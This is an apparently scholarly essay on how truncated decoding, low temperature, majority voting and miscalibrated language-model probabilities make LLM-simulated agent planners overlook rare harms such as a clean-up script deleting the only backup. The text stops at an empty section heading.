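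Truncation can rule out a particular text without ruling out the outcome it describes. A model that can't reproduce a news report word for word can still report the same event. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that about 4% of the tokens human writers chose fell outside the 0.95 nucleus, and about 8% outside the 0.9 nucleus. If those exclusions were independent, truncated sampling could reproduce hardly any human passage of 200 tokens, though the researchers point out that they may not be independent. It is more worrying that the exclusions fell disproportionately on content words, since those words distinguish one outcome from another.

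Khanbayov and Kurban's method shows that two truncation rules can produce different texts but the same outcome. They run both rules together. The program draws a token under the looser rule and adds it to both texts if the stricter rule also allows it. Otherwise, the program draws again under the stricter rule for that rule's text, and the two texts diverge. On one problem, min-p and nucleus sampling diverged at the ninth token, but both texts reached the right answer. Over 200 problems with five runs each, the 0.98 and 0.99 settings differed in accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Top-k sampling with *k* = 10 and nucleus sampling at 0.7 diverged in 99% of cases and differed in accuracy by 2.3 points. Some divergences came after the answer, because the texts continued to the length limit.

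These results are reassuring only about common outcomes, because a correct answer is one the model reaches often and by many routes. The 95% interval on that 2.3-point difference runs from 5.2 points in one direction to 0.6 in the other, so an outcome with a 2% chance could have disappeared unnoticed.

Under some conditions, the losses compound. Banayeeanzade and colleagues consider a model that ranks some bad tokens above good ones, so that a cutoff strict enough to exclude the bad tokens also discards a constant fraction of the valid continuations. They prove that if this happens at *m* positions, the share of valid texts that remain reachable shrinks exponentially in *m*. For instance, losing a fifth of the valid continuations at each of twenty positions leaves about 1% of the valid texts. The theorem doesn't show that any outcome is lost, because the remaining texts might still describe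 every outcome.

Truncation is more likely to erase a whole outcome when a harm can occur at any of many steps. For example, an agent might simulate a job of twenty commands, where each command has a 4% chance of corrupting the data and the simulator reports each result in a single token. The chance of corruption somewhere in the job is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or 56%. Nucleus sampling at 0.95 cuts the 4% token every time, so no simulation of the job includes corruption, even though it is more likely than not.

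### Temperature on tokens and on whole texts

The effect of low temperature on outcomes is easy to misjudge. The squaring at a temperature of 0.5 happens token by token. It does not apply to the probabilities of complete texts, an idea that Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call a common misconception. Write α for 1/*T*, and let the sums run over all the complete texts that begin with a given first token. The weight of that token is then

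$$\Big(\sum_{y} p(y)\Big)^{\alpha} \ \text{(token by token)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_{y} p(y)^{\alpha} \ \text{(whole texts)}.$$

The difference can reverse the effect on a rare harm. Suppose that the first token settles whether the script deletes the backup, with a probability of 2%, or succeeds, with 98%. The deletion has one wording. Success has a hundred equally likely wordings, at 0.98% each, which differ only after the first token. At a temperature of 0.5:

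- Token by token, the weights are 0.02² and 0.98², and the deletion falls to 0.04%.
- For whole texts, they are 0.02² and 100 × 0.0098², and the deletion rises to 4%.

Sharpening whole texts favours outcomes that can be worded in only a few ways. More generally, *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that it favours a token when the text after it is more predictable. Sharpening whole texts and sharpening each token separately differ less towards the end of a text, and *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves that they give the same probabilities for the last token, because no text follows it.

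The temperature setting familiar to developers applies to one token at a time. Sharpening the distribution over whole texts would require an infeasible sum over every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly regenerating parts of a text and accepting or rejecting each change. The effect of ordinary temperature sampling depends on when the simulator varies its wording. If the hundred reports of success already differed in their first token, it would also raise the probability of the deletion from 2% to 4%. If the simulator instead commits to a result before varying its wording, the same setting can make the deletion fifty times rarer.

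### Truncation and de minimis rules

Some philosophers have argued that a sensible decision-maker should ignore very small chances. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) explains the appeal with Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in return for a little money. The promise is almost certainly false, but if the reward is large enough, paying has a higher expected value than refusing. A *de minimis* rule avoids this conclusion. *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* (Smith) describes such rules as using a threshold, usually a probability, to separate the possibilities a decision must take into account from those it may ignore.

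Perhaps an agent should neglect remote possibilities, but the two cases under nucleus sampling at 0.9 count against defending truncation as an automatic way to do this. Nucleus sampling discarded the 8% harm and kept the 0.8% harm, whereas a de minimis rule with a threshold of 1% would consider the first and ignore the second.

Hewitt and colleagues' ε-sampling is the truncation method closest to a de minimis rule, but it applies its fixed threshold to tokens. With a threshold of 0.0003, an outcome reached through ten successive 20% branches survives, although its probability is about one in ten million. An outcome with a 2% chance disappears if that chance is split evenly among a hundred possible first tokens, because each has a probability of 0.02%. No token threshold is equivalent to a fixed threshold for outcomes, and rewording an outcome can change whether it is discarded.

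De minimis rules have a similar problem, because they require deciding what counts as one possibility. Pruss (2022) imagines a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some huge *N*. The game is clearly worth playing, but every result has a probability below the threshold, so a rule that ignores improbable results would ignore them all. Pruss then considers a more charitable reading, in which the rule ignores small possibilities only until their total probability reaches the threshold, but objects that this doesn't specify which ones to ignore.

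Nucleus sampling works much like that second reading, with 1 − *p* as the threshold and tokens discarded in order of probability, least probable first. In Pruss's game all the results are equally probable, so only an arbitrary tie-break could decide whether the losing number or the best prizes are discarded first.

*Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* raises the same difficulty for catastrophes. If we divide a substantial risk of human extinction finely enough, say by the exact moment of extinction, each piece falls below the threshold, though it would be absurd to ignore the total. The essay's remedy, tail discounting, ranks outcomes from best to worst and ignores only the extreme ends, and only when their probabilities are tiny. With a 1% threshold, this rule would still count the loss of the backup however the simulator worded it, because all the ways of losing it add up to 2% at the bad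 end. A decoder can't do this, because it ranks tokens by probability alone.

*Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) discusses a further objection to de minimis rules, that they must apply either locally or globally and run into problems both ways. Truncation is about as local as a rule could be. Someone who follows a de minimis rule estimates a chance before setting it aside, and can reconsider if the stakes turn out to be high, but an agent whose simulator has discarded the harmful outcome has no estimate to reconsider.

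### What premise 4 has to say

The fourth premise of the suspicion was that rare harms are improbable continuations. But any particular text of 200 tokens is improbable, including the most ordinary report of success. The conclusion needs the more specific premise that every text describing the harm contains at least one token that the decoding rule discards at that point. If most of the harm's probability, but not all of it, lies in such texts, that would support the weaker conclusion that simulations show the harm too rarely.

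A rare harm doesn't necessarily meet either version of the premise, and a likely harm can meet the stronger version, as the earlier case with a 56% chance of corruption showed. The premise is most plausible when the simulator states the result early, in a word or two, and gives success a high probability. It is least plausible when the simulator describes events through several uncertain steps, or often follows good news with "but".

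One can check whether a particular truncation rule erases an outcome in a particular simulator by first generating a thousand simulations with unmodified sampling. If the model gives the lost backup a 2% probability, about twenty simulations will include it. One can then identify which of those contain only tokens that truncation would have kept. Weighting each of these by $1/(Z_1 \cdots Z_T)$, adding up the weights and dividing by a thousand gives an estimate of the loss's probability after truncation. The check requires the model's next-token distributions, so it is easiest with an open-weight model.

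## What do repeated sampling and majority voting do to minority outcomes?

In practice, an agent usually runs only a few simulations of an action and must base one decision on them. Even if its simulator assigns the full 2% probability to losing the backup, the agent can still fail to account for that outcome when it combines the results.

### Self-consistency

The best-known way of combining samples comes from research on reasoning. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had a model generate many worked solutions to the same question, with some randomness. A program then extracted the final answer from each and kept the most common one. If the *m* solutions end in the answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the method returns

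$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where the sum counts how many of the answers equal *a*. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM model solved 56.5% with one greedy solution and 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples.

The method relies on the question having one right answer. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on the final answer more often than faulty ones do. If 40% of the solutions are right and the other 60% are spread over dozens of wrong answers, the right answer will nearly always win without a majority. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each solution by the probability the model gave it. With an adjustment for length, this scored 74.1%, about the same as the plain vote, because the model gave its solutions similar probabilities.

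### Disagreement that isn't error

Simulated outcomes can also differ because the environment is random, so the same action can have different results. *PlanU* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on planning under uncertainty, distinguishes this randomness from the randomness of a language model's output. A majority vote treats all disagreement as if it came from the model. If eleven simulations of a coin toss give six heads and five tails, the vote returns heads and discards the five tails, even though they weren't mistakes and were the only sign that the toss could go either way.

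Suppose an agent runs eleven simulations with unmodified sampling, and an outcome has probability *p* in each. The chances that it appears at all, and that it wins a majority, are

$$1-(1-p)^{11} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k} p^k (1-p)^{11-k}.$$

The lost backup, with a probability of 2%, appears in about 20% of batches but wins the vote in only about one in 37 million. An outcome with a probability of 30% appears in 98% of batches but wins in only about 8%. As the number of samples grows, the vote converges on the most probable outcome. With 101 simulations, the 30% outcome wins only about once in 77,000 batches. Majority voting therefore works like greedy decoding applied to outcomes instead of tokens, with the advantage that it counts different wordings of an outcome together.

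The most common outcome can win the vote without a majority. Suppose 40% of simulations end well, 20% end with a lost backup, 20% with a crashed nightly job and 20% with a corrupted log. Success will usually win, although 60% of the simulations end badly. Sorting the same results only into "good" and "bad" would usually make "bad" the most common result.

People who use language models to forecast real events often avoid this problem by asking the models for probabilities and pooling them. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) describes earlier work that took the median of the probabilities given by twelve models and reached accuracy comparable to a human forecasting crowd. If every model gives an event a 30% chance, the median is 30%, but a vote on whether it will happen would be a unanimous no. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) still uses voting for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions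 about the future, and takes the median for numerical ones. Voting is reasonable if the aim is to get as many answers right as possible, but the clean-up agent needs to decide whether a 2% chance of losing the backup is too high.

### One bad simulation in eleven

Suppose ten of the eleven simulations end with some free disk space, worth 5 units, and one ends with the backup gone. The agent can combine the eleven scores in several ways. It then runs the script if the result is above 0, the value of leaving the disk alone. The table shows the results for a loss of 1,000 units, as before, and for a loss of only 40, perhaps because someone could rebuild the backup in an afternoon.

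| How the agent combines the scores | Loss of 1,000 | Choice | Loss of 40 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the majority outcome | +5 | run | +5 | run |
| Median | +5 | run | +5 | run |
| Average | −86.4 | leave | +0.9 | run |
| Average of the worst three | −330 | leave | −10 | leave |
| Worst case | −1,000 | leave | −40 | leave |
| *True expected value* | −15.1 | leave | +4.1 | run |

With a vote or a median, one simulation that ends badly can't change the choice, however bad the outcome. The median is useful for pooling stated probabilities because extreme values have little effect on it, but when an agent pools simulated outcomes, the extreme one is what it needs to take into account.

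The average is the only rule in the table that gives the right choice in both columns, but it is noisy. One deletion in eleven is 9%, several times the true rate of 2%, so the danger looks greater in this batch than it is. With a loss of 100, the average would be −4.5 and the agent would leave the disk alone, even though the true expected value is +2.9. These errors cancel out across many batches.

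Judging an action by its worst simulated outcome lets a single simulation rule out the action, even if that outcome is very improbable or the simulation is wrong. The rule also rejects more actions as the number of simulations grows, since a larger batch is more likely to contain a terrible outcome.

Averaging the worst few sampled futures is a compromise known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026), which doesn't use language models, defines it as the average over the worst fraction α of the sampled futures, with the number of futures rounded up. With α = 0.25, that means the worst two of eight futures or the worst three of eleven. The method deliberately gives bad futures more weight than their probability.

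*RCSP* (Han and Zhu, 2026) compared this approach with averaging in a small test, using simulated robots that drove through narrow passages among moving obstacles. A planner that subtracted a CVaR penalty from expected progress had no collisions in 60 runs, and a version that averaged the risk had one. Both planners also had a short-range safety filter that could override their commands. Without the filter, the CVaR planner collided in 47% of runs, so the filter mattered far more in this test than the choice between CVaR and average risk.

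An agent could also have a language model summarize the eleven simulations in prose. A summary such as "The script normally frees some space and finishes quickly" omits the minority outcome, just as a majority vote does. If the summary instead says "Ten runs went well and one lost the only backup", a model that reads it can weigh the loss. The summary depends on the instructions and the model. Because it is also generated text, decoding can drop the minority outcome a second time.

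On WebDreamer's scale from 0 to 1, even averaging the scores would let the agent run the script. Ten complete successes and one disaster average 0.91, well above the 0.5 given to an action that is only on track.

All these rules fail when the batch contains no deletion, which happens about 80% of the time with eleven simulations. Every rule then returns +5. The agent would need 149 simulations to have a 95% chance of at least one deletion. A single deletion makes the average negative in any batch of up to 200 simulations.

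### RAP and the planners after it

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, introduced an early and influential planner called RAP, short for Reasoning via Planning. The same language model proposes actions and predicts their results, and the program arranges the predictions in a tree by a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Each round has four stages:

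1. From the current state, the program follows the tree downwards, choosing actions that have scored well or that it has rarely tried.
2. At the edge of the tree, the model proposes several new actions and predicts the state that each would lead to.
3. The program picks one of them and continues with further predicted actions and states, until it reaches an end or a depth limit.
4. It uses the rewards collected along the way to update the value of every action on the path.

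In Hao and colleagues' pseudocode for RAP, the program draws one next state for each proposed action and stores it as that action's only successor. Deng and colleagues instead describe RAP as querying the simulator several times and keeping the most frequent state. Under both descriptions, the tree holds one next state per action and reuses it on later visits.

Hao and colleagues use agreement between samples as a measure of confidence. In mathematics problems, where an action is a sub-question and the next state contains its answer, RAP samples several answers and uses the share that give the most common one as part of the reward. If RAP scored the clean-up script this way, ten successes out of eleven would give a confidence of 0.91. The figure would be the same if the other simulation had ended in an unexpected gain of 1,000 units, because it depends only on how many samples disagree.

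Neither feature was a flaw in the tasks Hao and colleagues built RAP for. They tested it on stacking blocks, school mathematics and logic puzzles, where each action has one correct result. With a 33-billion-parameter Llama model, RAP solved 64% of the block problems on average, while the same model solved almost none when it reasoned step by step without a search.

Deng and colleagues show how the design fails when results vary. One stock always earns 0.9. Another earns 1 with a probability of 60% and nothing otherwise, so its expected profit is 0.6. The most frequent result of buying the second stock is a profit of 1, so a planner that keeps only that result prefers the second stock and ignores the 40% chance of earning nothing. RAP still performed poorly when Deng and colleagues prompted it to consider uncertainty.

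Their own planner, PlanU, keeps every state that an action has led to and represents the action's returns with 50 values spread across the distribution. An outcome with a 2% chance would correspond to about one of the 50. They tested PlanU on block stacking in which a fifth of the actions failed at random. With Llama 3.1 8B, PlanU solved 84% of the four-step problems, while RAP solved 55%. A modified RAP that tracked a distribution over returns solved 75%, which suggests that much of the gain came from keeping the distribution. These results are only weak evidence about rare harm, because PlanU takes its next states from the environment instead of from a language model's predictions, and a failed action in this test only wasted a step.

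More recent planners differ in which predicted outcomes they keep. The survey of text world models by Li and colleagues covers RAP and several other tree searches, planners that look one step ahead, and systems that use a simulator only to check or rank proposed actions. Some designs have no vote over outcomes because they predict only one. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) greedily predict one observation per action, then use a second model to estimate the chance of eventual success from there. Choosing among four proposed actions this way succeeded in 66.4% of games in ALFWorld, a household text game, compared with 56.9% for a majority vote over the four actions themselves.

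So even one predicted future can be more useful than a majority vote. The predictions were exact for 99.7% of the observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26% of those that revealed new objects. When the agent opens an unfamiliar drawer, the simulator produces only one guess about its contents.

When the planner in *GATS* (2026) has records of an action, it returns the most common effect, with a confidence that rises with the number of observations and reaches 1.0 after ten. It would therefore return success with full confidence for an action that had worked 49 times and destroyed something once.

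Other systems keep minority outcomes, so an outcome that occurs in one of fifty samples is still recorded at that frequency. *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-Generated Procedural Knowledge for Virtual Laboratory Planning* (2026) groups a language model's repeated predictions by state and action, and records how often each next state occurred. In *CASSANDRA* (2026), each node in the search tree represents the distribution of states that a sequence of actions might produce, and the planner estimates that distribution by sampling again from the start each time.

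### More samples from a truncated distribution

Keeping every sample doesn't help if the harm can't occur in any of them. If the deletion has probability *q* after decoding, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* simulations is $1-(1-q)^n$, which is zero for every *n* when truncation has set *q* to zero. Low temperature leaves *q* above zero, so enough samples can make up for it. At a temperature of 0.5, about 3,300 simulations of the six-token example would give a 95% chance of seeing the deletion.

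In their work on truncated decoding trees, Li and colleagues note that repeated sampling wastes effort by generating the same likely texts repeatedly. Their alternative starts with one greedy text, goes back to the most probable untried token that survived truncation, continues greedily from there, and repeats, so every text it generates is new. But they point out that even exploring every branch would produce only texts that truncated sampling could already produce.

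The method also changes what a count of samples means. Li and colleagues found that giving each distinct text one vote was the most reliable choice for reasoning problems. Those votes would make a poor forecast, because if the search found two reports of success and one of deletion, deletion would get a third of the votes whatever its probability. The program computes each text's probability under truncation, so a planner could weight the votes by that instead.

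Truncation also makes agreement among samples misleading. With nucleus sampling at 0.9, all eleven simulations in the six-token example end well, so a confidence score like RAP's would be 1.0. The deletion can appear in the simulations only if the developer loosens the cutoff or changes the prompt so that the model gives "delete" enough probability to pass it.

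## Does the model's full distribution give rare harms their due?

With truncation off and the temperature at 1, simulated outcomes occur as often as the model's probabilities imply, which helps only if those probabilities are roughly right. Running the clean-up script is a mistake whenever the chance of losing the backup is above about 0.5%. The true chance is 2%, so a model could understate it by a factor of four and an agent that ran enough simulations would still leave the disk alone. If the model understated it by a factor of ten, the average score would be about +3 and the agent would run the script. A model that overstates risks can also make an agent refuse a job worth doing, for example by treating a 0.1% risk as a 1% risk.

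A model's probabilities can be wrong because the model fits its training text badly, or because the text is a poor guide to how often things happen.

### A language with known probabilities

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so there is nothing to check a model's estimate against. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, got round this with an artificial language. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated that model as the language itself, since it assigns an exact probability to every sentence it can generate. Then they trained new models on its output and measured the error on each sentence *x* as

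$$\text{error}(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_L(x),$$

where $p_L$ is the probability in the artificial language and $p_M$ is the new model's estimate. A negative error means that the model gives the sentence too little probability.

The new models were GPT-2 models of several sizes and an LSTM, an older kind of neural network. After training on a million sentences, they gave too little probability to most of the 500,000 fresh test sentences, and the shortfall was worse for rarer sentences. When LeBrun and colleagues continued training to 30 million sentences, the error fell at first and then levelled off. On sentences that a model saw repeatedly in training, the error vanished after about five passes. This doesn't help a simulator much, because it mostly has to generate descriptions that nobody has written before.

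Part of this result follows from the measure. The average error over sentences drawn from the language equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another that is never negative. Any imperfect model will therefore underestimate on average by this measure, and it can do so even when the total probability it gives an outcome is exactly right. Suppose there are two ways to report the lost backup, each with a true probability of 1%, and the model gives them 1.9% and 0.1%. The total is still 2%, but the average error is −0.83, the same as if the model had given each report less than half its true probability.

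To find where the missing probability went, LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 random edits to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens, and scored the 15 million results. The model gave the garbled sentences too much probability but did not overrate the most common sentences. So some probability does leak from unusual but well-formed text into nonsense, much as the smoothing account of Hewitt and colleagues predicts.

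Some of the clean-up agent's untruncated simulations will be garbage. If the garbage displaced every outcome in proportion, the remaining simulations would have the right frequencies. The rarity pattern makes proportional displacement doubtful. But the pattern applies to rare texts, which aren't necessarily rare outcomes. A long account of success is a rarer text than a short report of a deletion, so it may lose a larger share of its probability.

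*When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026) provides similar evidence from models that generate graphs, meaning networks of points and links. It compares the patterns in the generated graphs with those in the training data. A measure of missing probability was 0.13 to 0.22 for the rare patterns and at most 0.008 for the more common ones, and some rare patterns never appeared.

### Unlikely events and impossible ones

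Larger language models have no known true distribution to compare with, so later tests check only whether the model ranks events in the right order. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested five models, from BERT to MPT, on 1,215 pairs of sentences. The models almost always gave "The teacher bought the laptop" a higher probability than "The laptop bought the teacher". They were less consistent, though still better than chance, when both events were possible and one was merely unlikely, as with a nanny tutoring a boy and a boy tutoring a nanny. A sentence's score was also a poor guide to the score of another sentence that described the same event in different words, which matters when the probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of its different wordings.

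*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) used a harder comparison. It tested whether 35 base models, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, give a possible but odd event more probability than an impossible one. In one pair, a car is given a parking ticket "by the explorer" or "by the brake". An explorer could conceivably write a parking ticket and a brake can't, but "brake" is more closely related to cars. On English pairs of this type, no model did better than chance, and many did worse. The models did much better when the impossible word was unrelated to the rest of the sentence.

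In the Pythia family, accuracy on these pairs never rose above chance at any model size from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, or at any stage of training, while it improved on the other comparisons. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on how closely a word is related to its context. The test covers only 154 English pairs and one type of impossibility (objects doing what only living things can do). Still, it suggests that a model used as a simulator may give a consequence too little probability just because the words for it have little to do with the action. For example, if a clean-up script stops the payroll run because both use the same temporary folder, the model may underestimate the chance of that result because the word "payroll" has little to do with cleaning up a disk.

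### People write about what is unusual

Even a model that fit its training text perfectly would reproduce how often people write about events rather than how often the events happen. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) call this gap "reporting bias" in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. They compared crashes in the United States in 2006 with mentions of crashes in about a trillion words of web text.

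| | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The last column is only a rough guide, since the web text isn't limited to one country or year. But someone who estimated frequencies from the mentions would conclude that 23% of these crashes involve airplanes, when the true figure is about 0.002%.

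News coverage of deaths is skewed in a similar way. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* compares 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of these deaths but received 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage, although terrorism killed 16 people that year.

Some bad outcomes get no extra attention. In the web text, "won the race" is more than six times as common as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that people leave out what everyone expects, mention what they care about, and rarely bother with facts that are unusual but trivial. The bias also depends on the type of text. People write about a wiped home directory, but they probably don't write about a nightly job that skipped four files, even if that happens far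 more often.

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested whether models correct for reporting bias. They compared how often people blink, eat, die and so on with the scores that three early models gave to those verbs. The models' scores diverged further from the real frequencies than raw counts of web text did (3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for BERT and GPT-2, against 2.94 for the counts). The models scored rare events such as dying even higher than those events' share of the text. When BERT filled the gap in "The person is ___.", its top choice was "killed", at 7.5%.

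Shwartz and Choi also had GPT-2 and its predecessor continue simple stories using truncated decoding or beam search. When a man turned on a faucet, the smallest GPT-2, with nucleus sampling at 0.9, wrote that "the fire broke out". The largest GPT-2, with top-k sampling at 10, wrote that the man's blood sprayed everywhere. Under beam search, both sizes of GPT-2 wrote that a man who received a parking ticket was arrested. Shwartz and Choi give these only as examples and don't count them, and the models are weak by current standards. Even so, the examples are evidence against the simple version of the suspicion about truncation, because these decoding rules let through disasters that hardly ever follow from turning on a faucet.

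Larger models may have less of this problem. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of objects, which writers seldom mention because everyone knows them. "Green banana" is more common in books than "yellow banana", and RoBERTa ranked green first. For objects with one typical colour, picking the colour that books mention most often is right 44% of the time. The largest GPT-3 and PaLM models, given five worked examples, were right 82% and 81% of the time. As models grew very large, their answers resembled the book counts less and human judgements more.

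That is good evidence that a large model can infer what is usual from text that dwells on the unusual, but it doesn't show that the model has the proportions right. A model can learn that most bananas are yellow without learning how many are green, and for the backup, the proportion is what matters. Liu and colleagues' prompt also began "It is known that most", which calls for a general truth. A simulator has to continue a particular story, which is where people report the exceptions.

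### Comparison with official statistics

In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) compared models' distributions with the real ones in ten American datasets on subjects such as health, drug use, income and arrests. In one method, they asked the model a yes-or-no question, such as whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, and read off the probabilities it gave to the two answers. In another, they asked for the probability itself, in bands five percentage points wide. A score of 0 means the model does no better than a crude baseline, such as treating all answers as equally likely, and 100 means its distribution is statistically indistinguishable from the real one.

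The best open models averaged 22 out of 100 when scored on their answer probabilities and 41 when asked to state the probability. On questions that specified several characteristics of a person, the averages fell to 17 and 33. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open models on a subset of those questions. But giving the population average for everyone would have scored 46 there, and according to the paper, using this as the baseline would put every model close to zero. Web access did not improve GPT-4.1's score on 11 tasks where it had scored zero.

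These models are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may do better. A more basic limit is that the benchmark adds up absolute differences, so it gives little weight to errors about rare harms. A model that gave a 2% event no probability would be off by only 0.04 on a scale that runs to 2. Estimates of 0.1% and 4% fall into the same band, and the score doesn't record whether an estimate was too high or too low. None of the ten datasets covers accidents or causes of death. The results are a reason to distrust a model's frequencies in general, but they don't show which way to correct them.

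### How probability is spread over valid answers

A model may also rank the possible results sensibly but put far too much probability on a few of them. Banayeeanzade and colleagues distinguish "order calibration", which is whether valid tokens rank above invalid ones, from "shape calibration", which is whether the valid tokens share the probability reasonably. They find failures of both kinds across 14 models.

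Their program measures order by taking a candidate token, completing the text greedily, and having another language model judge whether the result is acceptable. In a storytelling task, valid tokens appeared far down a Qwen3.5 model's ranking, mixed with invalid ones. Larger models ranked the tokens only modestly better. The researchers then sampled only from tokens judged valid in the first two steps, and a measure of how much the texts differed in meaning rose to 0.40. Among settings that kept at least 80% of the texts valid, the best top-k setting reached 0.33, while nucleus sampling and sampling without truncation both reached 0.25. The results varied widely between runs, but they don't suggest that switching off truncation alone restores much variety.

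The cleanest test of shape is to ask a model for a random American state. Each of the fifty should have a probability of 2%, which happens to be the chance of losing the backup. Llama 3.1 8B passed on order. When the decoder knew how many tokens were valid at each step and kept exactly that many, it could reach full diversity with no invalid answers. Ordinary decoding rules couldn't, because the probability was too concentrated on a few states and the rules couldn't tell where the valid ones ended. Raising the temperature doesn't solve this, because it also feeds the huge number of invalid tokens further down. (Newer models have the same trouble. GPT-5.5, asked for a random city, repeatedly answers Valparaíso, Chile.)

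A second theorem shows that these losses compound over a text, as the losses from strict cutoffs do. It assumes that valid tokens rank first and that the probabilities fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next. For nearly all texts to be valid, the probabilities must fall steeply, and each point where the text could branch then cuts diversity at least roughly in half. Ten such points leave at most about a thousandth of the diversity that an even spread would have.

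This study defines diversity as an even spread over all valid answers, and it shows that models concentrate probability where they should spread it evenly. An even spread would be a bad forecast for the script, which should succeed 98% of the time. A distribution that is too steep at the top would give unlikely outcomes too little probability, but the study doesn't test whether models also turn a 98-to-2 split into 99.9 to 0.1.

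### Can training repair the distribution?

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, ask whether low diversity is inherent in language models. Their measure is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide, which for a distribution *p* is

$$C(p) = \sum_a p(a)^2.$$

They divide the model's figure by the human one, so a ratio above 1 means too little diversity and a ratio below 1 means too much.

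They fine-tuned four small models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on answers to three large opinion surveys. Before this training, three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth started closest to 1. A little fine-tuning made its ratio worse, reaching 2.22 on one survey, but more data improved it. Beyond about 3,000 examples, all four models stayed within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. On programming problems, two of the models began with too much diversity, and fine-tuning reduced it. The researchers also prove that the gap between $C(p)$ and $C(q)$, where *q* is the model's distribution, is at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from *p* to *q*, so a model that fits the target closely must also have close to the right diversity.

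So the loss isn't inherent, and it doesn't always go in one direction. But rare outcomes barely affect the measure. For the backup, *C* is 0.98² + 0.02², or 0.9608. A model that gave the deletion no probability would have a *C* of 1 and a ratio of 1.04, well within the 10% that counted as success in the surveys.

Fine-tuning could still correct the probability a model gives to a rare harm if the training examples were records of real outcomes. Three thousand records of runs like this one would include about 60 lost backups, which the model could learn from. If the risk were one in 10,000, the same number of records would most likely include none. Developers usually post-train models with other aims, and doing so can narrow what a model samples.

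### Vivid disasters and dull failures

None of these studies compares the probability a model assigns to a technical accident with a known accident rate. The directions below are inferences from the evidence on text and on model errors, and some are better supported than others.

| Kind of harm | Example | Model's probability is likely to be |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic, and widely written about | a plane crash; an agent that wipes a home directory | too high |
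| Dull, with no visible symptom | a backup that silently skips a few files | too low |
| In a system unrelated to the task | a disk clean-up that stops the payroll run | too low |
| Common in requests for help | a script that stops with a permission error | unknown, perhaps too high |
| Dependent on one server's set-up | a search pattern that matches the backup folder | unknown |

The first row has the strongest support, because the bias in the text is enormous and early models made it worse. The effect may be weaker in larger models. Dull failures are underreported, and models give too little probability to unusual text. Both should lead a model to underestimate these failures, though nobody has tested the two together. People ask for help online when something breaks, not when it works, which could make familiar errors look more common than they are.

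The lost backup belongs partly in the first row and partly in the last. Stories of deleted data are popular, but whether this script deletes this backup depends on file names that appear in no training text. The style of the simulation probably matters too, because a prompt that reads like a news report elicits text in which something went wrong, and one that reads like a tutorial elicits text in which the command works.

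These errors can change which outcomes truncation removes. Suppose the popularity of such stories raises "delete" from 2% to 6% in the six-token example, taking the extra 4 points from "succeed". "Delete" now ranks fourth, and because the three tokens above it add up to 88%, nucleus sampling at 0.9 keeps it, though it removed "delete" at its true probability of 2%. If the model puts a silent failure at 0.1% when its true probability is 2%, switching truncation off would make the failure possible again, but an agent would need about 3,000 simulations for a 95% chance of seeing it once.

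## Can a model state a risk that it would never sample?

Truncation removes improbable text, but a sentence about an improbable event can be very probable. Suppose someone asks a model what could go wrong with the clean-up script, and the model assigns 60% probability to an answer that starts "Deleting the only backup". Top-k, nucleus sampling and greedy decoding would all keep that answer, even though the loss has a probability of only 2%. This is the main objection to the suspicion about decoding, whose fourth premise is that rare harms are improbable continuations. That premise may be true of simulated outcomes, but it needn't be true of stated risks.

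Stating a risk also takes much less computation than finding it by simulation. An agent needs 149 untruncated simulations for a 95% chance of seeing the deletion at least once. If the model instead generates "There is a 2% chance that this deletes the only backup", a program can calculate the expected value of −15.1 from that one sentence.

The objection holds only if a model can describe a distribution that it doesn't reproduce when it generates one outcome at a time. There is good evidence that models can do this, but most of it concerns probabilities well above 2%.

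### The same answer 200 times

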